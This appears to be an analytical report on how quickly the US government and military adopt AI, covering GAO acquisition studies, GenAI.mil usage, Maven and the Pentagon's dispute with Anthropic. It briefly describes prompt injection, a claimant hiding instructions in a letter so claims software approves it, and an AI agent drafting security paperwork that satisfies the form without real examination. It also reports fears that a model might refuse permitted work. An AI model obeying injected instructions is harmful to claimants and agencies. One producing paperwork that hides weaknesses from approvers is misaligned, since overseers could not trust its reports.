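GAO's July 2026 *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* covers 104 programmes on which the Pentagon expects to spend more than $2.4 trillion. The Pentagon's major defense acquisition programs are now expected to take just over 12 years on average to deliver an initial capability, which usually means that some units have the system and can operate and maintain it.

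The 43 programmes that have reached this point took an average of 132 months, or 11 years. Another 17 expect to take 149 months. The headline figure is therefore closer to current plans than to past results, but it may well be too low, because it leaves out six programmes with no new delivery date and eight others pushed back intermediate steps such as testing.

This time is counted from the start of the programme, and much of it goes on designing and building something that doesn't exist yet, so it isn't an adoption lag in Comin and Hobijn's sense. A ministry that buys a finished chatbot skips the design and building.

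GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (June 2026) attributes much of the delay to how the Pentagon budgets. Programmes have to secure money years ahead, before anyone knows whether the design will work. Managers then have a reason to sign large contracts quickly, because uncommitted money may go to another programme. They also fix the requirements early, so a programme can spend a decade meeting a specification that is already out of date.

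The Pentagon has a faster route, the middle tier of acquisition, for programmes that can produce a prototype or field a system within five years. It works when the technology is ready. The F-15EX fighter, a new version of an aircraft from the 1970s, went into full-rate production within five years. The plan to give the B-52 bomber new engines also began on this route but will take 14 years.

GAO rates a technology's readiness from 1 to 9 and generally treats it as mature at level 7, when a prototype has worked in realistic conditions. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programmes entered the rapid pathway with immature technologies, some at level 3 or 4. Pentagon policy is vague enough to allow this, because the pathway isn't for programmes that mainly develop technology, yet programmes may use it to help a capability mature. Of 23 current programmes, 14 have no plan for a minimum viable product,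 a basic version that users could have early while engineers improve it.

Other causes of delay are more mundane. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to ‘struggle’ with key weapons development timelines* reports that the second battery of the Dark Eagle hypersonic missile will be at least six months late because production work standards were missing or unclear. The Army found that some technologies in a new short-range air defence missile were less mature than the contractors had reported. All 13 Space Force programmes in GAO's assessment had setbacks in 2025, many from problems with component suppliers. The Pentagon agreed to GAO's recommendation that rapid programmes start with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately.

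Software programmes can be just as slow. The Space Force spent 13 years and over $7 billion on OCX, a largely software-based system for controlling GPS satellites, then cancelled it in April 2026. The Army has been trying since 2018 to give soldiers augmented-reality headsets. It bought nearly 10,000 of the first two versions, which didn't meet soldiers' needs and will go into storage.

### Emergencies

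Governments sometimes move much faster. In February 2005, Marine commanders in Iraq asked for 1,169 mine-resistant vehicles, whose V-shaped hulls deflect blasts from below. Southern African armies had used such designs since the 1970s. The Marine Corps relied mainly on armoured Humvees instead, and roadside bombs kept killing their crews.

Robert Gates became defence secretary in December 2006 and made mine-resistant (MRAP) vehicles the Pentagon's top purchasing priority in May 2007. He set up a task force, shifted money from other programmes and got the orders a DX rating, the same rating that OpenBrain's contract has in *AI 2027*. The Marine Corps had already signed contracts with nine companies, so factories could start quickly. About 1,500 vehicles were in Iraq by the end of 2007. By mid-2009 the armed forces had fielded more than 13,000 in Iraq and Afghanistan, and they eventually bought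 about 27,000 for over $40 billion.

The first large deliveries came about seven months after Gates's decision, but almost three years after the Marines' request. The factories worked quickly once they had orders, and most of the delay came before anyone senior decided the problem was urgent.

The Trump administration launched Operation Warp Speed in May 2020 to supply Americans with 300 million doses of Covid vaccine, the first of them by January 2021. Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at GSK, led the scientific side, and General Gustave Perna ran logistics. The government backed six vaccines and paid for factories and doses before the trials had finished. The FDA authorised the Pfizer vaccine on 11 December and Moderna's a week later, about seven months after the launch.

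The companies still ran large clinical trials, but saved time by making doses during them. This put money at risk if a vaccine failed, but didn't require patients to take an untested product. Two of the six vaccines never got US authorisation. Progress slowed at the end, when states, hospitals and pharmacies had to give the injections. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of December, but fewer than 3 million had received a first dose by then.

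The Pentagon tried again to speed up adoption in August 2023, when Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones within 18 to 24 months, mainly to deter China. The Pentagon found roughly $500 million for it in each of two budget years. According to press accounts, it had received only hundreds of drones by the August 2025 deadline because systems were unreliable, expensive or slow to make. It had also struggled to find software that could command large numbers of drones from different companies.

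| | Mine-resistant vehicles | Operation Warp Speed | Replicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the product proven? | Yes, in earlier wars | No, but the government backed six | Only some of the drones |
| Money | Over $40 billion in total | More than $10 billion | About $1 billion |
| Who was responsible? | Gates | Slaoui and Perna | Hicks, who left seven months before the deadline |
| Tolerance of waste | High | High | Limited by the small budget |
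| Result | About 1,500 in Iraq after 7 months | Two vaccines after 7 months | Hundreds of drones after 24 months |

A proven product helps, though Warp Speed managed without one by paying for several candidates. That only works with a lot of money and a tolerance for waste. The vehicle programme was wasteful too. Many early models were too heavy for Afghan roads, and the military later scrapped about 2,000 vehicles it didn't think worth shipping home. Having someone in charge is probably necessary but not enough, since Replicator had a very senior sponsor for most of the programme.

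Three cases are too few to show which of these conditions matters most, especially since people best remember the emergency efforts that succeeded. In both successes, Americans were also dying in large numbers from the problem the product addressed, whereas Replicator was meant for a war that might never happen. That difference supports the Yale reviewer's point that demand matters as well as capacity.

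Horowitz's theory points to another difference. Both fast successes involved an unusual rush to make and deliver a product, but they required much less change in how people worked than Replicator did. Soldiers could drive a mine-resistant vehicle on the patrols they already ran, and nurses already knew how to give injections. Replicator's drones needed common control software and units that knew how to fight with them.

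### Which cases resemble a chatbot?

Giving staff a chatbot is like supplying the mine-resistant vehicles, but easier. The product works, civilians already use it, and people can fit it into their existing jobs. Once a government has a contract and security approval, it can add users without manufacturing or shipping anything, though someone has to pay for the computing power. The 4G network is another useful comparison, because the provider delivers something new through equipment already in place. Both cases suggest that access can spread in months if a senior official wants it to, which fits the quick spread of chatbots in the US military in 2026.

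Warp Speed is a better model for AI that doesn't work reliably yet. A government could pay several companies to build the same tool, test all the versions and keep the best. It could also prepare its networks and train staff during the tests, as the vaccine makers filled vials during their trials. But if the tests showed that none of the tools was good enough, this preparation would not make any of them safe to use.

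AI in weapons has more in common with Replicator and the programmes in GAO's assessment. AI built into a new missile can't enter service before the missile does. Engineers can avoid some of this delay by designing weapons so that the software can be replaced separately, and most of the programmes GAO surveyed reported using or planning some form of modular design. Ukraine, which is under constant attack, also has far more reason to accept unfinished weapons than a country at peace.

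The electric factory and OCX are the closest precedents for changing a ministry's core casework. Being able to copy software in seconds doesn't help much when the old system has to keep running during the changeover and staff have to learn new jobs at the same time. Neither Gates nor the leaders of Warp Speed had to reorganise an institution's everyday work, so their success is weak evidence that a government could change core casework in months.

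## Why does it take so long to put AI into government use?

Suppose our ministry were an American agency that wanted software to read disability claims and propose decisions. It would have to write down what it needs, get the money, sign a contract, complete a security review, test the system, connect it to the case files and retrain its caseworkers. Some of these steps can overlap, so the whole process usually takes less time than doing them one after another.

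### Requirements and money

A requirement states what the system must do, such as how accurately it must read a medical letter and which claims it must leave to a person. Agencies have no standard time for writing requirements. Maven is a Pentagon system that picks out possible targets in satellite and aerial images for people to assess. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), the Pentagon first funded Maven without well-defined requirements because it wanted the technology quickly. Officials then found that they couldn't hold companies to weekly deliveries because the contracts lacked clear requirements. They are adding performance measures to the next contracts. The original decision wasn't obviously wrong, since a new technology is hard to specify before anyone has used it.

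The President normally sends Congress a budget in February for the financial year that starts in October, and agencies begin work on their requests months earlier. A new project can therefore wait well over a year for its own money. If Congress hasn't approved new funding by October, it usually keeps agencies going on the previous year's terms, which generally rule out new projects. This process gives elected representatives control over public spending, and an agency that spends money without their approval breaks the law. An agency can avoid the wait by using money it already has, but that is much easier for a chatbot subscription than for a new claims system.

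### Contracts

Senior leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) told GAO that awarding a contract under the standard federal purchasing rules can take two years. Officials have to research the market first, and getting the contract approved can take up to a year. These rules give competing companies a fair chance and help the government avoid overpaying. In 2025, President Trump ordered officials to remove most provisions that aren't required by law. GAO did most of its work before agencies began using the shortened rules, so the two-year figure may be out of date.

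An Other Transaction agreement is exempt from most of the standard federal contracting rules. The Pentagon used these agreements in mid-2025 to sign up four leading AI companies, for up to $200 million each. The agreements suit companies that don't want to set up special accounting systems just for the government. In exchange, the government loses some standard protections, such as the right to examine a contractor's costs, unless officials negotiate for them.

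Agencies can also save time by ordering under a contract that someone else has already negotiated. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) did this for an AI tool that helps communities plan for disasters, because it would have missed its deadlines if it had negotiated a new contract. But the existing contract's terms didn't let FEMA require the vendor to test whether the tool worked after the award.

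### Security approval and testing

Before a system can run on official networks, a senior official has to accept its security risks by granting an authority to operate. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium, says this routinely takes the Army, Navy and Air Force three to six months or longer, but cites no source for the figure. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it can take up to two years (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). The two estimates are compatible if Courtney means ordinary cases and Stanley means the slowest ones.

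The claims software would have access to thousands of people's medical records. A claimant could also hide instructions in a letter to make the model approve the claim, an attack known as prompt injection. An agency that skipped the security review might learn about such weaknesses only after someone had exploited them. But the review can't remove all of the risk. Courtney cites federal guidance from 2025 acknowledging that attacks on AI systems are more numerous and powerful than the available defences.

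Testing checks whether the system does its job. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology told GAO that well-defined universal tests for AI don't exist yet, so each agency has to work out its own. This step has no usual duration either. FEMA staff found that software for assessing disaster damage struggled to tell different types of homes apart, and they expected more errors on images from regions unlike those in its training data. Our ministry could have the same problem if it trained its software on letters from one group of hospitals and then used it everywhere.

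Testing can also show that an agency shouldn't buy a system. VA tried SoKAT, software that looked for signs of suicidal thoughts in veterans' survey answers. VA dropped it in January 2023 because the improvement over its existing tools didn't justify the cost.

### Data, computers and staff

The claims software needs access to old cases, which the ministry may keep in several databases with different formats and access rules. If the data is secret, the model also has to run on computers cut off from the internet. Microsoft took 18 months to make GPT-4 available in its Top Secret cloud, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). Using an ordinary commercial service would have been much quicker, but would have put secrets on computers outside the government's control.

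Staff can start using a chatbot fairly quickly. Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the Navy told its organisations to move to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal platform for commercial AI models, by 30 April. That deadline covers only access. To integrate AI into its casework, a ministry would also have to change its procedures and teach caseworkers to spot the software's mistakes. Otherwise, some caseworkers would probably approve whatever the software proposed and others would ignore it.

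### GAO's study of 13 acquisitions

GAO examined 13 AI acquisitions between October 2024 and April 2026. Four were at the Pentagon, four at the Department of Homeland Security, three at VA and two at the General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the government's shared purchasing. GAO analysed 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025 and interviewed the officials responsible, as well as officials at the Department of Commerce.

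GAO listed the six problems that most of the five departments raised in these interviews, then checked that all five had them.

| Problem | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Too few experts | VA software that helps assess veterans' benefit claims | Staff struggled to set good criteria for choosing a vendor |
| Data and intellectual property rights | FEMA's damage assessment software | FEMA couldn't share the results with federal and state partners |
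| Slow purchasing | The Army's shared AI infrastructure, Project Linchpin | Officials said that five years of development followed by maintenance doesn't suit AI |
| Unclear requirements and contract terms | The VA claims software | VA's standard security terms were out of date, so staff had to write new ones |
| Testing | GSA's chatbot platform, USAi | Staff repeatedly test models to see whether new versions justify their higher prices |
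| Pricing | Targeting software for the Army's XM-30 combat vehicle | The Army rejected a licence of about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or over $500 million a year in total |

The claims software at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which is close to what our ministry wants, had two problems that had little to do with the AI model. VA needed people who could tell a good bid from a bad one, and it needed contract terms that protected veterans' information.

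GAO chose the 13 acquisitions for variety, so they can't show how common each problem is across the government. GAO also didn't measure how many months each problem added. Officials' complaints are good evidence of the obstacles they face, but some obstacles, such as high prices, can badly hurt a project without delaying it.

By February 2026, agencies had retired three of the 13 systems, SoKAT and both FEMA tools. GAO gives a reason only for SoKAT. VA officials acknowledged that they hadn't recorded what they learned from it, even though VA has several other AI projects on suicide prevention. None of the four agencies required staff to keep such records, and officials said they had to work out for themselves how to buy AI. GAO recommended that all four collect and share lessons, and they agreed. Sharing lessons should be one of the easier ways to reduce delays, because an agency could copy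 a good contract clause instead of writing its own.

### How ChatGPT reached the Pentagon

GAO doesn't give start-to-finish dates for any of the 13 acquisitions, but most of those dates are public for another case, ChatGPT on GenAI.mil. Breaking Defense (2026) traces OpenAI's work for the government to a Pentagon contract in June 2025, though GAO dates all four companies' agreements to July. OpenAI announced in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* on 9 February 2026 that the chatbot was coming to the platform. In June, the company said it expected to launch in "early July" (Konkel and Kelley, 2026). ChatGPT went live on 31 August, more than 14 months after the June 2025 contract and almost seven months after the announcement.

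Security testing caused part of the delay. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) mentions months of testing, involving the National Security Agency and the agency that runs the Pentagon's networks, to get approval to handle sensitive but unclassified information.

When OpenAI got the contract, its leading model was o3. By June 2026 it had released GPT-5 and several newer versions, including GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. With a doubling time of four months, the frontier time horizon would have grown roughly twelvefold between the contract and the launch. The Pentagon's users waited a long time for access, but they received GPT-5.4, which left them much less than 14 months behind.

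Google had one of the same agreements, and its Gemini model was on GenAI.mil when the platform opened in December 2025, about five months after the July agreements. So the type of contract can't be why ChatGPT took so long. Grok, from Elon Musk's AI company, was also late. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in January that it would join the platform, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*, but it didn't arrive until the same day as ChatGPT.

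### Which delays could a government remove?

Some of the delay comes from rules that officials could change. The Army, for example, may approve an AI system for its office network and then require a separate assessment before soldiers can use it on computers in the field. A second check makes sense where conditions differ, but repeating the parts that don't depend on them only adds time.

Shortages of people and computers are harder to fix than rules. Officials responsible for software that detects attacks on government networks told GAO that a lack of data scientists and cybersecurity experts had delayed their work. Waiving a rule doesn't produce more of these experts, and it could make the shortage worse if more projects then need them at once. Computers that can run large models on secret data are also scarce, and more would have to be built.

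Officials also have personal reasons for caution. An official who approves the claims software can be blamed if it leaks medical records. Taking another six months is safer for the official, because the claimants who wait longer will probably never find out why. Fear of blame plausibly explains some of the delay, but the evidence is thin. It isn't among GAO's six problems, although officials might not mention it to an auditor. Incentives can also make officials hurry, as when weapons managers sign large contracts early to avoid losing the money.

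Whole organisations have incentives too. The Navy doesn't have to accept the Air Force's test results, even if both want similar software to predict engine failures. Courtney expects the armed services to resist any joint body that would take over their power to certify systems.

Other delays protect the public. White House guidance defines "high-impact" AI as AI whose output is a main basis for decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on people, and GSA officials said such systems need extra testing and monitoring. Our claims software would qualify. A president can withdraw guidance, as Trump did with several of his predecessor's AI policies in January 2025, but not the Privacy Act of 1974 or the constitutional right to due process. Someone who loses a disability benefit is entitled to an explanation and a chance to contest the decision. The ministry shouldn't buy software that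 can't give reasons a caseworker can check, even if it could do so quickly.

The Navy similarly bans personally identifiable and protected health information from GenAI.mil. Under that rule, our caseworkers could use the chatbot to draft a new policy but not to summarise a claimant's medical letter. A chatbot can therefore spread quickly partly because staff don't use it on the sensitive records involved in the ministry's main work.

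### The memorandum of January 2026

On 9 January 2026, Hegseth signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" force (Department of War, 2026). It sets up seven projects. Three are for fighting wars: Swarm Forge tests new ways to fight with AI, Agent Network develops AI agents to manage battles, and Ender's Foundry builds simulations. Open Arsenal and Project Grant use intelligence to develop weapons faster and improve deterrence. The other two are GenAI.mil and Enterprise Agents, which is meant to automate office work. Each project has one leader and shows its progress to senior officials every month. Its intended users had to give a first demonstration within six months.

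The memorandum also directs the Pentagon's AI office to have companies' latest models available within 30 days of public release. It calls this "AI model parity" and makes it a primary criterion for buying models. The Top Secret version of GPT-4 took about 18 times as long.

Several other orders target particular steps. The armed services had 30 days to deliver catalogues of their data, and anyone who refuses a data request from the AI office must justify the refusal within seven days. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive requirements that aren't in a statute and refer other problems to senior leaders. Air University quotes Hegseth as saying the Pentagon now treats such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

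The board and the reporting rules change incentives as well as procedures. Slow deployment now shows up in a monthly report, and the Pentagon may move money away from exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI. Officials may therefore concentrate on what the reports measure. It is easy to measure how quickly a model arrives, but an error that testing would have caught may not appear for months. The memorandum explicitly accepts some of this risk, stating that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That may be right for a chatbot that drafts travel forms, but it is much less convincing for Agent Network, whose scope runs from planning campaigns to carrying out attacks.

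The memorandum's requirement that new AI contracts allow "any lawful use" of a model seems to have slowed access. Anthropic wanted to bar the Pentagon from using its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or in connection with lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused, designated the company a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove its products from national security systems. In late August a federal judge ruled that these actions were "illegal and baseless" (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Claude still wasn't on GenAI.mil at the end of that month, almost eight months after the order to get the latest models within 30 days.

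### What the memorandum and Congress leave unresolved

Congress had taken a more cautious approach a few weeks earlier in the 2026 defence authorisation act, which became law on 18 December 2025. According to Courtney, the act gave the Pentagon 180 days to write a security policy for AI, covering threats such as prompt injection and tampering with models. It also requires a team to assess AI models, protected environments for experiments, and staff cybersecurity training that covers AI. These measures could eventually save time by giving the armed services a common standard, but until then they add to officials' work. The assessment team's framework isn't due until June 2027, almost a year after the seven projects were supposed to show results.

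Courtney, a Navy lieutenant, identifies six problems that neither document solves. The clearest is the approval process, which takes three to six months and so can't deliver a model in 30 days. The Barrier Removal Board deals with obstacles one at a time after they arise, but doesn't create a standing procedure for one service to accept another's approval.

Similarly, the data catalogues help the Army discover that the Navy has useful data, but if the two label their data differently, engineers have to convert it before they can retrain or independently test a model. Older contracts may restrict a model to one service, and the new contract language doesn't change them. The remaining three problems are that the services have different standards of evidence for tests, purchasing staff lack common training, and security is tested separately from performance. Because of the last problem, a model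 could perform well in normal use and still be easy for an enemy to fool.

His main proposal is to match the approval process to the risk. A chatbot for office work would go through automated checks in 72 hours. If one service had already certified software for logistics or intelligence analysis, the next service to adopt it would do a 15-day review. Weapons and targeting systems would still need the full process. He would also give certification back to the services if the new joint board missed its deadlines during its first 18 months.

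This seems sensible, since an error in a travel form does much less damage than an error in choosing a target. But the paper has no cost estimates and no evidence that a 72-hour check would catch the important weaknesses. The categories would also need careful definition, because the same chatbot can summarise both a public report and an intelligence assessment.

### Has the Pentagon met the 30-day target?

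ChatGPT has not taken long to reach government use. DefenseScoop quotes a person familiar with OpenAI's work who said, when ChatGPT launched on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil on 31 August, that GPT-5.4 was available and GPT-5.6 would follow "soon". GPT-5.4 had reached the government cloud by mid-June and must have been public by then, so it was at least 76 days old when Pentagon users got it. GPT-5.5 was already out in June, but GenAI.mil launched with the older model.

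One launch is only a partial test of the policy, because the Pentagon was adding a new company's product and some of the delay was for work it won't have to repeat. A fairer test is how quickly it can replace one version of ChatGPT with the next. Courtney suggests that GenAI.mil could make this easier if officials approve the platform once instead of each model separately. That would save a lot of time if new models didn't bring new security problems. Some do, especially when they can take more actions on their own, so the Pentagon would still need a quick check of each version.

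### Can AI write the security paperwork?

The Pentagon is testing AI agents that automate parts of the approval process. Edwards quotes Stanley as saying generative AI could do many of the compliance tasks, so people wouldn't have to "type out massive pages of documents every time". He gave no results from the pilot.

How much time AI could save depends on how much of the approval process is spent writing. Suppose an approval takes six months, two of which are spent preparing documents. If an AI agent prepared them instantly, the approval would still take four months. To reach 30 days, the Pentagon would also have to speed up the testing and the decision, and shorten the wait for a reviewer. That wait could even get longer if easier drafting led to more applications.

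The official who approves the system needs these documents to understand how it works and where it is weak. An AI agent with access to the system's settings might describe them more accurately than an engineer copying from last year's form. But if the agent only writes text that satisfies the form, the official will be approving a system that nobody has properly examined. The pilot therefore needs to measure how many weaknesses reviewers miss as well as how many days the agent saves.

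## How far have armed forces got with AI?

Everyone who works for the Pentagon has had access to a chatbot since December 2025, and by September 2026 more than half of them had used it. Only about 3% use Maven, the targeting system that has most changed how the armed forces work. Nearly all the numbers come from officials, who don't always count the same thing.

### How many people use GenAI.mil?

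The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025 with a government version of Google's Gemini. Hegseth told staff in an email, quoted by Joint Base San Antonio, that the platform was on the desktops of "all military personnel, civilians and contractors". According to Fortune (2026), the launch was hasty and some staff hadn't heard of the platform when it appeared.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, later said that there had been just 80,000 AI users in December. These were probably people who already used older military AI tools, because DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026) also quotes him complaining that people hadn't known where to find AI or what the rules allowed, "so we just blew through that" and launched Gemini. The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* took the 80,000 to be the number of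 people on GenAI.mil at launch.

In the same speech, on 12 June, Michael said that 1.5 million of the Pentagon's 3.5 million people were using AI "every day". This is almost certainly wrong. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that an official had counted 1.2 million "discrete users" in April, and the Department of War (2026) later said that over 1.6 million people "have used" the platform. Since 1.5 million falls between those two figures, it is a plausible count of everyone who had ever used it. The Department also put the number of prompts in the first six months at "tens of millions", which presumably means fewer than 100 million. If 1.5 million people had each typed one prompt every working day, they would have passed 100 million in a little over three months.

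Most of GenAI.mil's 1.6 million users seem to use it lightly. Even 100 million prompts would average only about 60 per user, or two to three a week. A minority of heavy users probably wrote most of the prompts.

Growth then almost stopped over the summer. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) gave the total on 2 July, and the Pentagon was still reporting "more than 1.7 million" on 31 August. On 24 September, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) attributed the weekly figure to a senior official. Weekly users can't outnumber the people who have ever used the platform, so if both figures are right, roughly 300,000 people tried it for the first time in under four weeks. That is possible, because the platform added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August, but the weekly figure might also count a person twice for using two models.

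| Date in 2026 | Reported users | What the number probably counts | Share of 3 to 3.5 million staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early February | 1.1 million | Everyone who had used it | 31–37% |
| 23 April | 1.2 million | Everyone who had used it | 34–40% |
| 12 June | 1.5 million | Everyone who had used it, despite the "every day" | 43–50% |
| 2 July | Almost 1.7 million | Everyone who had used it | 49–57% |
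| 31 August | Over 1.7 million | Everyone who had used it | 49–57% |
| Late September | Over 2 million | People who used it in one week | 57–67% |

The shares are ranges because Michael put the workforce at 3.5 million, while the figure in ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* (2026) and other accounts is "more than 3 million".

The September figure is the only one in the table that comes close to measuring regular use. If it is accurate, most of the workforce now uses the platform in a given week, which is remarkable after nine months. The figure would be more convincing if the Pentagon also published how many users returned the following month and how much of their work they did with the platform.

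### What do people do with it?

The Pentagon has mostly used GenAI.mil for paperwork. BGR reported that early users praised it for writing memos, making slides and drafting award packages. Michael's examples were job descriptions and the annual reports the Pentagon must send to Congress. He said one of these reports would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time, and that AI could draft it in five.

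Some uses are closer to military planning. Military Times reports that nine writers in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the platform to produce a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks. The Pentagon told Congress that this work traditionally takes a much larger staff six to nine months. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, the leader of a team working with the 101st Airborne Division said the team had built an AI agent that cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15. The team also cut another reporting task from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds.

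These are large savings, but officials picked the examples, and they come without any controlled comparison or independent audit. A fair test would give similar tasks to staff with and without the chatbot, have someone else grade the results, and include the time spent checking for mistakes. The five-hour report to Congress saved 195 hours, but if the draft contains an invented number and nobody notices, the Pentagon will have misinformed Congress.

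Even if the savings are real, they may not make the armed forces much more effective. A staff officer who finishes a memo sooner may use the extra time for more useful work or just to write more memos. Some service members told reporters that the platform was more like an ordinary commercial product than a "military force multiplier".

By June, staff had built more than 100,000 custom agents, meaning versions of the chatbot set up for particular tasks. Some people are therefore doing more than asking the occasional question, but the total is a poor guide to how many agents are still in use. Only 50,000 people, about one in thirty users, had signed up for training, and there was a waiting list.

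Pentagon and OpenAI officials don't intend to use the models on GenAI.mil for combat. The platform isn't cleared for classified information, so users can't ask it about most of the plans and intelligence that matter in a war.

### Maven

Project Maven began in 2017 as a programme to label objects in drone footage. The data company Palantir built the Maven Smart System for it, which now also uses radars, other sensors and intelligence reports to find targets such as vehicles or weapons stores. *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, calls the system the US military's primary AI operating system.

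The Maven Smart System spread faster during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran that began around the start of March 2026. A senior official said that the number of users had risen from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said that Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or more than 340 a day. That figure doesn't show how many targets the military would have struck without Maven, or how many of the strikes were mistakes.

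Maven is the clearest American example of integration. Stanley said that commanders rebuild their procedures around the software. The Pentagon has also started to retire older tools. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" data analysis systems. This is a sign of integration because organisations that merely give their staff a new program usually keep the old ones running.

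In March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record by the end of September. Programs of record have stable, long-term funding, so officials would no longer have to find money for Maven each year. Maven took nine years to get this far, not much less than the average of about 12 years that major weapon programs take to deliver an initial capability. But soldiers were using it long before then. Palantir told Congress in 2024 that Maven already had tens of thousands of users.

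It is less clear how much Maven has changed who makes decisions. Palantir says that people remain responsible for choosing and approving targets. In June, Michael went further, saying that specialists still drew up target lists "independent of AI" and that AI then helped to decide when to strike. This is hard to reconcile with the Reuters account, in which Maven identifies potential targets automatically. Perhaps he meant that AI finds objects in the data and people alone decide which of them go on the list. In that case people still hold the legal authority, but the analysts depend on what the software shows them. How carefully they can check 340 targets a day depends on how many analysts there are and how much of the checking they do with the same software.

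Other parts of the military are much further behind. Stanley said the Pentagon was "really good" at tactical uses, but couldn't yet connect its data on supplies well enough to prepare for a war lasting three to six months. According to officials in MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026), the Defense Logistics Agency handles roughly 13 billion transactions, and its staff still have to look in several systems for the same information. Some weapon parts take two to five years to buy, produce and deliver. AI might predict a shortage earlier, but only once the agency agrees on which of its records are correct.

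### Commercial models on secret networks

Large language models would be far more useful in war if they could read secret information, but the secure computers this requires are scarce. According to DefenseScoop, the Pentagon asked Congress for close to $30 billion for the 2027 financial year to build more of them in a programme called AI Arsenal. Congress was still considering the request in late September.

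OpenAI agreed in early 2026 to deploy its models in classified settings, after talks between the Pentagon and Anthropic collapsed, according to Business Standard's *Why OpenAI has hired ex-US Army secretary Dan Driscoll for 'security' role*. ChatGPT's slow arrival on GenAI.mil suggests that the agreement is better evidence of intent than of adoption. Anthropic had got much further, since Claude was part of Maven when the Iran campaign began.

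### How the Pentagon lost Claude

The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025, under a usage policy Anthropic had written for government customers. Talks on adding Claude to GenAI.mil began in September 2025 but broke down, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. Anthropic says it gave up all its restrictions except the two on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

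On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon issued two formal designations on 4 March under different laws, which is why the courts have been able to reach opposite results.

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked one designation of Anthropic as a supply risk, temporarily in March and permanently in August. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public. Days before calling Anthropic a risk, Hegseth had proposed using emergency powers to make it supply its technology, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. Lin thought this was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. She also found that Anthropic had no backdoor access to models in national security systems.

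On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, but held that this law doesn't require a bad motive by the company. It was enough that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the contract allowed (Associated Press, *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work.

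The Pentagon has a reasonable worry. A commander who has built a procedure around a model needs to know that it will still work in the middle of a war, and a supplier that can change the model can also change what it refuses to do. That is a reason to choose another supplier, which Lin said the Pentagon was free to do, but a much weaker reason to stop contractors from using Claude for tasks Anthropic doesn't object to. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has a practical argument as well as a moral one, since he thinks current AI isn't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

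They still disagree about what the restrictions are. Michael said on 20 November that Anthropic's terms of service forbid battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). If Anthropic's account of the talks is right, it had offered to drop those limits, though Michael may have been describing its standard terms.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. The court had not decided by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to rehear the case, because the full court has overturned similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

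The military kept using Claude after the President ordered agencies to stop. In late March it was still "deeply embedded" in military systems and supporting the bombing of Iran, according to a Washington Post account in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. By November, Michael said that the Pentagon wasn't using it for "war activities" or supply-chain work, but he did not say that all use had ended.

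GenAI.mil now offers three chatbots, so an office worker who loses one can switch to another the same morning. Replacing a model in Maven is harder, because engineers have to test how the new one behaves with everything connected to the system. Integration therefore makes a model hard to remove as well as to install, so the Pentagon has good reason to settle the terms of use before it integrates the next one.

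### Ukraine

Ukraine shows how quickly an army can adopt AI when it is fighting for survival. When Russian units jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, Ukrainian engineers change the radio or the software, and the Russians then adapt. Many of these engineers work in workshops near the front or talk directly to the pilots, so a new version can reach a unit within weeks.

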